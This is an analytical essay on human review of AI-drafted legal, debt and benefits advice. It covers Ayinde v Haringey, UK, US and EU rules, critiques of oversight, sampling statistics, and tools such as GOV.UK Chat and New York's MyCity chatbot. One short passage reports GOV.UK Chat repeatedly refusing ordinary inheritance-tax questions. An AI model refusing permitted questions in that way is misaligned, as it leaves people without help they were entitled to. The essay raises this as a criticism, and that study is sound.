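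Stuart Pearson argues that Caddy fits within this system because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each answer. This seems right, because the Act defines immigration advice as given by a person who knows that he is giving it. A model is not such a person, so the advice comes from the people who pass it on. But the supervisor's approval counts only if she is qualified for the subject. If she is registered for simple applications and approves a draft about an asylum claim, her approval is evidence that the service broke the law.

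### *Ayinde v Haringey*

The leading English judgment on checking began with a homeless man's claim that Haringey council should have given him temporary housing. Haringey Law Centre acted for him and instructed a barrister, who drafted a legal argument citing five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cases, the law centre dismissed the problem as minor citation errors.

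In the first judgment, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, in April, Ritchie (2025) ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. Two senior judges then considered whether to start contempt of court proceedings. They heard the case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's own legal research, and the High Court gave its judgment on 6 June in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025).

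No court has found that AI produced the false citations in *Ayinde*, although people often describe it as a case about invented AI citations. The barrister denied using generative AI to draft the argument. She said that she kept her own collection of cases, and that she might also have seen AI summaries in web search results without realising what they were. Ritchie rejected her account of where the cases came from but did not feel able to decide whether she had used AI. In June, the judges thought that either she had deliberately included false citations or she had used generative AI and her denial was untrue, but they did not decide which. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) lists a comment on the first judgment titled "This is not an AI case". The client in the companion case did admit that he had used AI tools.

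The judges decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her training and supervision. They referred her to her regulator. They accepted that the law centre's solicitor had not known the cases were false, but referred him to the SRA as well. Their concerns included how he responded after the council told him about the problem.

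The High Court also said that a lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in court or to advise a client. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on research that someone else did with AI, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. It therefore applies to a solicitor who approves a caseworker's AI-drafted answer. Advisers who are not lawyers have no such professional duty, although a court deciding whether a charity was negligent might well expect something similar.

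Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two and has a definite answer, so the judges could easily require it. They had no reason to consider a draft like the one in Leeds, in which every source is real but the missing fact is in an envelope at the client's old address. The judgment doesn't settle how far a reviewer must go to find that kind of mistake.

### The United States

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and many treat unauthorised practice as a crime. Definitions of practising law vary, but they often include applying the law to a particular person's facts. Federal rules make some exceptions, such as allowing people who are not lawyers to represent claimants at Social Security hearings. A benefits caseworker in Los Angeles can safely explain who qualifies for SNAP, but may be breaking the law by telling a tenant how to defend an eviction, whether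 or not a model drafted the answer.

Upsolve, a nonprofit, tested this boundary when it set out to train volunteers who are not lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt collection lawsuits. In 2022 a federal judge temporarily barred the state, on free speech grounds, from applying its rule to the programme. An appeals court threw out that order in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a test easier for the state to meet.

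A British charity can therefore let an experienced adviser without a law degree approve housing answers, while an American legal aid organisation usually needs a lawyer to be involved. For HANA, the New York tenants' tool, those lawyers are supervising attorneys, although paralegals approve most answers themselves.

In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association advises lawyers to understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, to protect clients' confidential information, and to check output independently before relying on it. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer who has tested a tool and found it reliable may need to check less of its work. The association also says that managers should set clear policies on AI, and that supervising lawyers should make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff, including non-lawyers, are trained and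 follow the rules. The opinion isn't binding, since each state sets its own rules of conduct, but state authorities often follow such opinions.

HANA's arrangement looks compatible with this, provided the attorneys have good evidence that paralegals can judge the answers they approve alone. An untested tool with a home-page notice that staff should use their own judgement would be much harder to defend.

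### Advice is not a decision

Laws on AI and automation mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. An advice service tells a client what it thinks the authority will or should decide, and the client chooses what to do. Most drafting tools therefore fall outside the strictest rules.

The EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes AI used by or on behalf of a public authority to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. An independent charity that uses AI to draft an answer about housing benefit isn't acting for the authority, so its tool would normally fall outside this category. A tool for counter staff in a public office is more likely to fall within it, particularly if the tool assesses eligibility and doesn't just explain the rules.

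Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July moved the date for benefits eligibility and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027.

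Britain's rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Organisations may base such decisions on sensitive information, such as health data, only in limited circumstances.

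| Use | EU high-risk benefits category | UK rules on solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A charity's tool drafts an answer on a benefit claim | Normally no | No, because the service decides nothing about the client |
| A public office's tool tells a visitor whether she qualifies | Arguable | Probably no, if the benefits authority decides afterwards |
| A benefits authority's tool refuses a claim | Yes | Yes, unless a person is meaningfully involved |
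| An advice line's tool chooses which callers get an appointment | Only if it acts for a public authority and the service counts as essential | Possibly, if losing the appointment has serious consequences |

An advice charity could easily overlook the last row. Turning away a tenant two days before her eviction hearing may affect her as much as many official decisions, and services that already turn clients away for lack of staff will be tempted to automate the choice.

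A drafting tool that falls outside these rules can still be unsafe. A client who is wrongly told that he cannot claim may lose as much as one whose claim an official wrongly refuses. He may even be worse off in one respect, because an official refusal usually comes with a right of appeal.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee automated tools in government. Green argues that such requirements can do harm as well as fail to help. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human nearest to a technology, such as the person overseeing it, can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

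One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

Put together and applied to advice services, the argument runs like this:

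1. A service uses a tool that it knows is sometimes wrong, and justifies this by having a person approve every draft.
2. The justification works only if that person catches enough of the mistakes.
3. In practice, reviewers let many mistakes through.
4. The requirement therefore gives clients less protection than it promises.
5. It still reassures managers, funders and regulators, so the service adopts a tool that it would otherwise have tested more carefully or rejected.
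6. When a wrong answer harms a client, the reviewer's name is on it, although other people chose the tool and set her workload.

So the requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable and moves the blame to someone who had little control over it.

The experiments with caseworkers and doctors give good support to the claim that reviewers miss many errors, though nobody has published a miss rate for advice supervisors. The argument is weaker on what counts as catching "enough" errors. Green was writing mainly about governments, which can often choose not to automate a decision. An advice service that rejects a drafting tool still has to answer the same questions with too few supervisors, so a fairly high miss rate may be tolerable if drafts plus review produce fewer wrong answers than the old method. To make this defence, a service must first measure how often each method produces wrong answers.

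Green similarly concludes that, before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to show that its use is appropriate and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency would then submit both to public scrutiny. A charity could do a modest version of this by measuring how often its checkers miss errors and giving its trustees that rate before launch, instead of assuring them that a human checks everything.

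*Ayinde* partly fits Elish's description, since the judges penalised and referred the individuals closest to the mistake. But the law centre shared the costs, and the judges also called for practical measures from people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. They said the court will ask in future cases whether those leaders took such measures.

### What a named reviewer adds

Naming the supervisor who approved an answer lets an investigator ask what she was shown, what she checked and why she approved it. Without her name, the service may never find out whether the mistake lay in the facts, the source or the review. The client's redress does not depend on the name, although one reply to Green and Elish is that a named reviewer provides some. Compensation comes from the service and its insurer, and the ombudsman can act because the activity is regulated. Someone who acts on a chatbot's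 answer usually has no redress, and only 40% of consumers realise this, according to The Paypers.

Local knowledge is a better argument for human review. A supervisor may know that a certain council agrees to repayment plans if the client rings before Friday, or that an adviser in her second month tends to forget to ask about judgments. No approved source list contains either fact. The benefit therefore depends on who reviews the answer. A supervisor in a distant office who works from a pooled queue may have no more local knowledge than the model.

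Defenders of human review also point out that people can stop a bad tool. Complaints from French counter staff probably helped to stop the roll-out of Albert, but those staff had unions to speak for them. A supervisor who rejects a bad draft protects one client, but the tool may make the same mistake for the next adviser. She can stop the tool only if the service has given her that power.

These replies are good reasons to keep a human reviewer. They don't answer Elish's complaint, because a reviewer can help clients and still take the blame for failures her managers caused.

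### What makes the responsibility fair

It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for an approval if she had a real chance to get it right. The EU's list of what a supervisor needs, which covers competence, training, authority and support, is a sensible start even for services outside its scope, but it leaves out time. The service should set her quota well below the number of proper checks she could finish without a break, and on a busy morning it should let the queue grow or ring clients back later. A manager who tells her to clear the queue anyway takes over part of the responsibility for the errors she misses.

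Training has to cover the tool as well as the law. Even a debt specialist with 15 years' experience may not expect a fluent, correctly cited draft to describe the law of the wrong country. She should see examples of the tool's real mistakes, with a new set whenever the supplier changes the model, and be told how well she did at reviewing drafts with planted errors. She also needs to know which subjects she may not approve, especially immigration.

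The supervisor should be able to reject a draft without justifying the delay, send a question back for more facts, and refuse to review a subject she doesn't know. She should also be able to switch the tool off for one subject until somebody has looked into a repeated mistake. The service needs a named manager who must respond to her reports, because a supervisor who keeps reporting the same fault and hears nothing will reasonably stop. The Paypers notes that the FCA now wants firms' incident reports to include significant AI failures and near misses. A seriously wrong draft that a supervisor catches is a good example of a near miss.

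If the supervisor in the Leeds case had four minutes to check the answer, knew that the tool often overlooked judgments, and approved the draft without reading it, she would deserve much of the blame. If she had 40 seconds, had warned her manager twice about missing judgments, and could not switch the tool off, most of the blame would belong to the people who put her in that position, even though hers is the only name on the answer.

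## Checking only some answers, or none

A supervisor who has 40 seconds for each of 100 drafts could instead spend nearly seven minutes on each of ten. Those ten would get a proper check, but no second person would read the other 90. Services short of supervisors can make this trade in several ways, and each lets through different errors.

| Arrangement | Errors most likely to get through | How the service would find them |
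|---|---|---|
| Experienced advisers approve their own drafts | Facts the adviser didn't think to ask about | A supervisor's later review of her cases |
| Supervisors check only high-risk questions | Serious questions that look routine | A sample of the unchecked questions |
| Supervisors mark a sample after release | Anything outside the sample | The sample, if the error is common enough |
| Advisers or clients use a bank of vetted answers | Out-of-date answers, and right answers to the wrong question | Review dates, and a sample of the matches |
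| The public uses the tool directly, with warnings and links | Anything the automatic filters don't stop | Monitoring, complaints or journalists |

### When experienced advisers approve their own drafts

The main attraction of self-approval, which the Caddy team was considering for experienced advisers, is a shorter queue. A supervisor who takes four minutes a check and gets 12 queries an hour returns each one after 20 minutes on average. If advisers approved the answers to a third of the queries themselves, the average for the rest would fall below nine minutes, provided the rest were no harder to check than those the advisers approved.

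An adviser with ten years in benefits may know very little about old credit card debts, so a service should give permission to self-approve by subject. Even a debt specialist may forget to ask about a court judgment, and under self-approval nobody else will ask before the client acts. The service also loses information about the tool. When a supervisor rejects a draft, there is a record of what was wrong with it, but an adviser who sees a bad draft may ignore it and look the answer up.

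### Checking only the risky questions

A service can have supervisors check only the answers to questions where a mistake would do most harm, such as those about evictions, court papers and appeal deadlines. It has to sort the questions before anyone has answered them, usually by subject. The question from Leeds would probably count as routine, because it is about an old credit card and doesn't mention a court.

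Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 200 of them on high-risk questions, and 15% of both the high-risk and low-risk drafts are wrong. If supervisors check every draft in a hurry and miss 40% of the errors, 12 wrong high-risk answers and 48 wrong low-risk ones reach clients. If they check only the high-risk drafts, they can take longer over each and might miss 20%. But if the sorting recognises only 90% of the high-risk questions, about eight wrong high-risk answers still reach clients, three of them unread, along with all 120 wrong low-risk ones.

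With these figures, the change reduces serious errors only if the sorting identifies more than 75% of the high-risk questions. A service can measure this by having a supervisor review a random sample of the "low-risk" cases, with the call recordings, and count how many were actually high-risk. The service also has to decide whether about four fewer serious errors are worth 72 more of the other kind. Some of those may matter a lot, since a wrong answer about a benefit claim can cost a family hundreds of pounds a month without looking urgent.

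### What a clean sample shows

With sampling after release, answers go out at once and a supervisor marks a random selection later. Suppose she marks 300 and finds no errors. If one answer in 100 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The true error rate is therefore probably below about 1%, with what statisticians call 95% confidence. In general, when n answers contain no error, the upper limit p is the solution of

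(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she would have to mark about 3,000 answers without finding an error. A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

A sample with no errors shows much less about any one subject or adviser. If only 15 of the 300 answers were about eviction, up to about 18% of the eviction answers could be wrong. An adviser whose last 20 answers were all right could have an error rate of up to about 14%, so 20 good answers are a weak reason to let her approve her own answers.

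The 1% limit also holds only if the answers are selected at random and the marker spots every error in them. Debt advice providers in England have so far chosen their own files for quality checks, which would not meet the first condition. If the marker notices only half of the errors, the limit becomes 2%.

Sampling finds errors only after clients have received the answers. If a service gives 1,000 answers a week and checks 20, a fault that affects five clients a week will last about ten weeks on average before one of the faulty answers is checked, and by then about 50 people will have had a wrong answer. If the service has kept its answers and its clients' phone numbers, it can search for the other people affected and call them, though for some the correction will come too late.

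A change to the model, the sources or the law restarts the count, because the earlier answers came from a different system or applied different rules. At 20 answers a week, a service needs 15 weeks to reach 300, so it will never reach that number if its supplier replaces the model every three months. A change to a single page on council tax restarts the count only for answers that draw on that page, whereas a new model could affect any answer. Before switching models, the service can put the old 300 questions to the new one. This should show whether the new model does worse on those questions, but not how well it answers unfamiliar ones.

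### Garfield.Law's plan to check less

Garfield.Law, which the SRA authorised in 2025, began by checking everything and planned to move to sampling. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The customer uploads an invoice, and the system looks for problems such as an expired time limit, then drafts a reminder (£2) or a formal letter before action (£7.50). It can take a claim as far as preparing the papers for trial, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

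The system takes no step without the client's approval, and it cannot propose case law, where the SRA sees a high risk of invented material. The SRA also expected closer oversight of claims in the launch phase and requires the firm to have insurance. The client's approval is mostly a check on the facts, because a plumber, for example, knows whether a customer has paid him but probably not whether the letter follows the court's rules.

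At the launch, the firm's founder, the litigation solicitor Philip Young, was reading every document himself. The Law Gazette pointed out that this would clearly not be viable if the system became popular. Young planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach". In Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025), he said that technology could check the documents first and people could then read only those it flagged. This would miss any mistake the software didn't flag, so the firm would also need to check some documents at random.

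The firm says its clients have started more than 600 claims and that it recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year, figures repeated in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. It has also won its first trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a judge at Wandsworth County Court awarded a freelance consultant the full £7,000 she had claimed and dismissed a counterclaim. The Law Gazette reports that the judgment is unpublished.

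These are signs of a working business, but they don't show how often its documents are wrong. Garfield does not appear to have published how many documents Young corrected, or announced a move to sampling. Its letters also get a check that an advice charity's answers do not, because the debtor who receives them has good reason to point out mistakes. That check doesn't happen when the debtor never responds.

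### Why a vetted answer can still be wrong

The Caddy team also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers. Advisers could use these without a supervisor's review, and Caddy might eventually give them straight to clients with basic legal questions, according to Stanford Law School. The appeal is that a specialist could spend an hour on an answer that advisers will use 500 times, while a supervisor could not spend that long on each draft.

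But an answer is accurate only for a particular date, place and set of facts. An answer on debt relief orders that a specialist vetted in March 2024 would have mentioned the £90 fee, and the same text would have been wrong the following month.

The software also has to match each new question to an answer in the bank. Suppose the bank's vetted answer to "Can I claim Universal Credit with £17,000 in savings?" is no. A woman whose £17,000 includes £3,000 of recent disability back pay types exactly the same question. She gets an answer that was right when the specialist approved it but is wrong for her, and she loses a benefit she could have claimed. Similarly, someone in Dundee who asks about bailiffs could get a vetted answer based on English law.

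A mistake in the bank goes to everyone who asks that question, whereas one that a supervisor misses in an ordinary draft goes to a single client. But correcting the bank once fixes the answer for all later clients.

A careful service would store each answer with its date, the nation it covers, its source pages and the facts it depends on. Software could then withdraw the answer whenever a source page changed, and ask the adviser to confirm those facts before displaying it. The service would still need to review a sample of questions with the answers given, because rereading the stored answers can reveal outdated ones but can't show whether a good answer was given to someone it didn't apply to.

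### GOV.UK Chat and direct release

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions without anyone reading the answers first. The Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website, added it to the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. In the seven weeks before the launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

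In GOV.UK Chat, software does the checking that a supervisor would otherwise do. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system classifies each question and has a separate response for requests for advice. One filter blocks inappropriate questions and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Automatic monitoring flags possible problems for staff, and specialists also read conversation logs. These methods can find a false statement or an answer that departs from the guidance, but they are much less likely to reveal that a user left out an important fact, unless something in the conversation hints at it.

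The reported 90% accuracy comes from a fairly strict test. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and answers that fail often still cover part of the question. The tool answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of all 15,000 early questions with the same accuracy, about 1,300 answers fell short before the official launch, many of them because they left something out.

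The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried the tool on common tax questions in May. It handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it answered that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that accuracy on the group's questions seemed lower than 90%, though the sample was small and covered only tax.

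LITRG also asked the tool whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The answer began with a plain no, but the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would have to pay. The answer went on to suggest checking, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line. The Government Digital Service says the tool does not attempt to give advice, but telling a pensioner that he does not have to repay the money is very close to advice. A human adviser would first have asked whether he had any other income.

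The tool can also be too cautious. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got only refusals, even after rewording the question. A refusal is safer than a guess, but someone who is refused several times may ask a general chatbot, which will probably answer.

Before they start, users of GOV.UK Chat see a warning that AI can make mistakes, and each answer links to its sources. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes inaccuracy as a small, unavoidable risk that users should know about. Users may not act on the warning, since people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment hardly ever followed a chatbot's links.

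The warning also affects who pays for a mistake. A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax, and perhaps a penalty. The tax authority may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if, among other things, the taxpayer's reliance on it was reasonable. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to get a penalty overturned because of an AI error, since the app repeatedly reminds users to check its answers. The warning may therefore weaken a taxpayer's case even if it does little to stop people relying on the answers.

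### New York's chatbot and Texas's slower approach

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following year. Its answers wrongly stated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which help people on low incomes pay rent.

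The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the head of the city's small business department had said government could not lose people's trust "even one time". The city nevertheless left the chatbot running, adding disclaimers, improving some answers and apparently narrowing the range of questions it would take. In NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called the decision to keep it running "reckless and irresponsible".

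New York City's AI chatbot stayed online for nearly two more years. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani was looking for savings to close a large budget gap, so the chatbot's errors alone may not have been enough to end it.

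The disclaimers could not have protected everyone at risk, because only people using the chatbot would see them. If a landlord relied on a wrong answer and turned a tenant away, the tenant would probably never learn that a chatbot was involved, so she could not report the error.

Lone Star Legal Aid, which serves part of Texas, has introduced AI tools to its own staff first. In spring 2026 it launched an assistant for internal policies and Juris, a research tool for lawyers. *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) reports that as of September it was still preparing NAVI, a chatbot for the public. NAVI is meant to help people identify their legal problem, explain it in plain language and direct them to services in their county. Knowing the user's county should prevent some errors of the Dundee kind.

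This order gives the organisation experience of running such tools while the users can still recognise a bad answer. But good results from Juris would be weak evidence that NAVI works well. A lawyer who reads a wrong statement about eviction notices may well spot it and press the feedback button, whereas a tenant facing eviction is likely to believe it. Because user feedback will miss the most convincing mistakes, the organisation will need lawyers to mark a random sample of NAVI's answers.

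### What the debt advice sector has proposed

In April 2026, the Money Advice Liaison Group, which works with organisations across the debt sector, published MaPS-funded research on AI with Wyser, which builds AI tools. The research produced a "Safe-Use Framework" with a three-level roadmap, intended to give services and regulators a shared vocabulary for present and future uses of AI. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) does not describe the levels, so it is unclear which answers, if any, the framework would let clients receive without human review.

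Its general position, which is clearer, is that services can't simply switch on self-service tools without strong safeguards, because debt cases are complex, many clients are vulnerable and the public has limited trust in AI. Wyser's founder, Mark Pearce, sees a place for carefully designed tools "for the right clients at the right moments". His company could profit from selling them, but he puts equal weight on cutting advisers' administration, which carries less risk.

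The exploratory research relied on interviews with people who work in debt advice and did not test any product, according to Credit Connect's *MALG secures funding for debt advice research* (2026). It can therefore help a service decide what to worry about, but it provides no error rate to compare with that of a supervised tool.

### Is an unchecked answer better than none?

The case for sending AI answers to clients unchecked starts with the people whom services already turn away, many of whom will ask a general chatbot instead. Citizens Advice reports that clients have been harmed by acting on bad advice from these chatbots, and that some don't believe an adviser who contradicts the chatbot. A tool that searches only good sources and links to them should give better answers. The Government Digital Service claims that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used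 assistants, but its summary of the pilots gives no figures for the comparison.

Direct release could also give advisers more time for other people. Julie Bishop, director of the Law Centres Network, told Law360 that tools for people who can help themselves would free law centres to sit down with those who can't. She compared Garfield's software to supermarket self-checkouts, which she said became popular because someone is always nearby to help. On that view, people using an unchecked tool need an easy way to reach a person, which is hard to provide if the service released the tool because no staff were free.

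The argument against direct release is that a trusted name makes people less careful. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users in a 2023 pilot of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. The write-up gives no figure for how many did, and the model is now obsolete, but there is little reason to think that better models make people more cautious. A chatbot carrying a well-known advice charity's name would probably have a similar effect.

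People who use free advice services also find it hard to recover from a mistake. Someone with no savings can't easily absorb a penalty or pay a solicitor to reopen a case. They may never connect a lost appeal with an answer they read three months earlier, and if they don't, the service won't hear about the mistake. A chatbot also wouldn't reach everyone the services turn away. Citizens Advice estimates that 1.6 million British adults have no phone, tablet or laptop, and GOV.UK Chat needs a smartphone and does not translate its answers.

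Suppose a service turns away 100 people, who then ask a general chatbot. It gets 20 answers wrong, and 40% of the people act on its answer without checking it, so eight act on a wrong answer and 32 on a right one. The service's own tool would get only ten wrong, but 90% would act on its answers because they trust the service's name, so nine would act on a wrong answer and 81 on a right one. These figures are invented, but they show that when people trust a tool more, more of them can act on wrong answers even if it makes fewer errors, while many more also act on right ones.

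Which effect matters more depends on the subject. If a tool wrongly tells a man he can't claim a benefit, and he would otherwise have done nothing, he is about as well off as before. If it wrongly tells him to ignore a court letter, he may lose a home he would have kept. A service could reasonably release unchecked answers about which benefits exist and how to apply, while leaving questions about evictions, court papers and deadlines to advisers.

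To choose, a service needs to know what the people it turns away do instead, and how often its tool and a general chatbot are wrong on the same questions, counting omissions as errors. It also needs to know how many users act without opening the source, and how many of the resulting mistakes those users could put right. If the tool draws in people who would otherwise have seen an adviser, the service also needs to compare the tool with the adviser.

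The trial of Housing Helper in Southwark, south London, should settle part of this. Housing Helper is Change Please's housing advice chatbot, which draws on sources such as Shelter and Citizens Advice and works in over 100 languages. The council identifies residents who might benefit, and they are randomly assigned to be offered either the chatbot or only the usual services, according to Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* (2026). About 9,000 households are due to take part, according to Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. People in the control group can still use ChatGPT or do nothing, so the comparison is close to the one advice services face.

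A small benefit could be hard to detect. Suppose 10% of households would normally become homeless or come close to it, only a fifth of those offered the chatbot use it, and using it lowers a household's risk to 8%. The rate among all households offered the chatbot would fall from 10% to 9.6%, which is well within the margin of error for a trial of this size.

The researchers will measure whether the chatbot reduces "homelessness duties owed" (Arundel, 2025, *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact*), which are the council's legal obligations to help people who are homeless or soon will be. The number could fall because good advice kept people in their homes, or because a wrong answer convinced some of them that they had no right to help and they never applied. To tell these causes apart, the researchers would need to follow up people who never contacted the council and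 have a housing specialist mark a sample of the chatbot's conversations.
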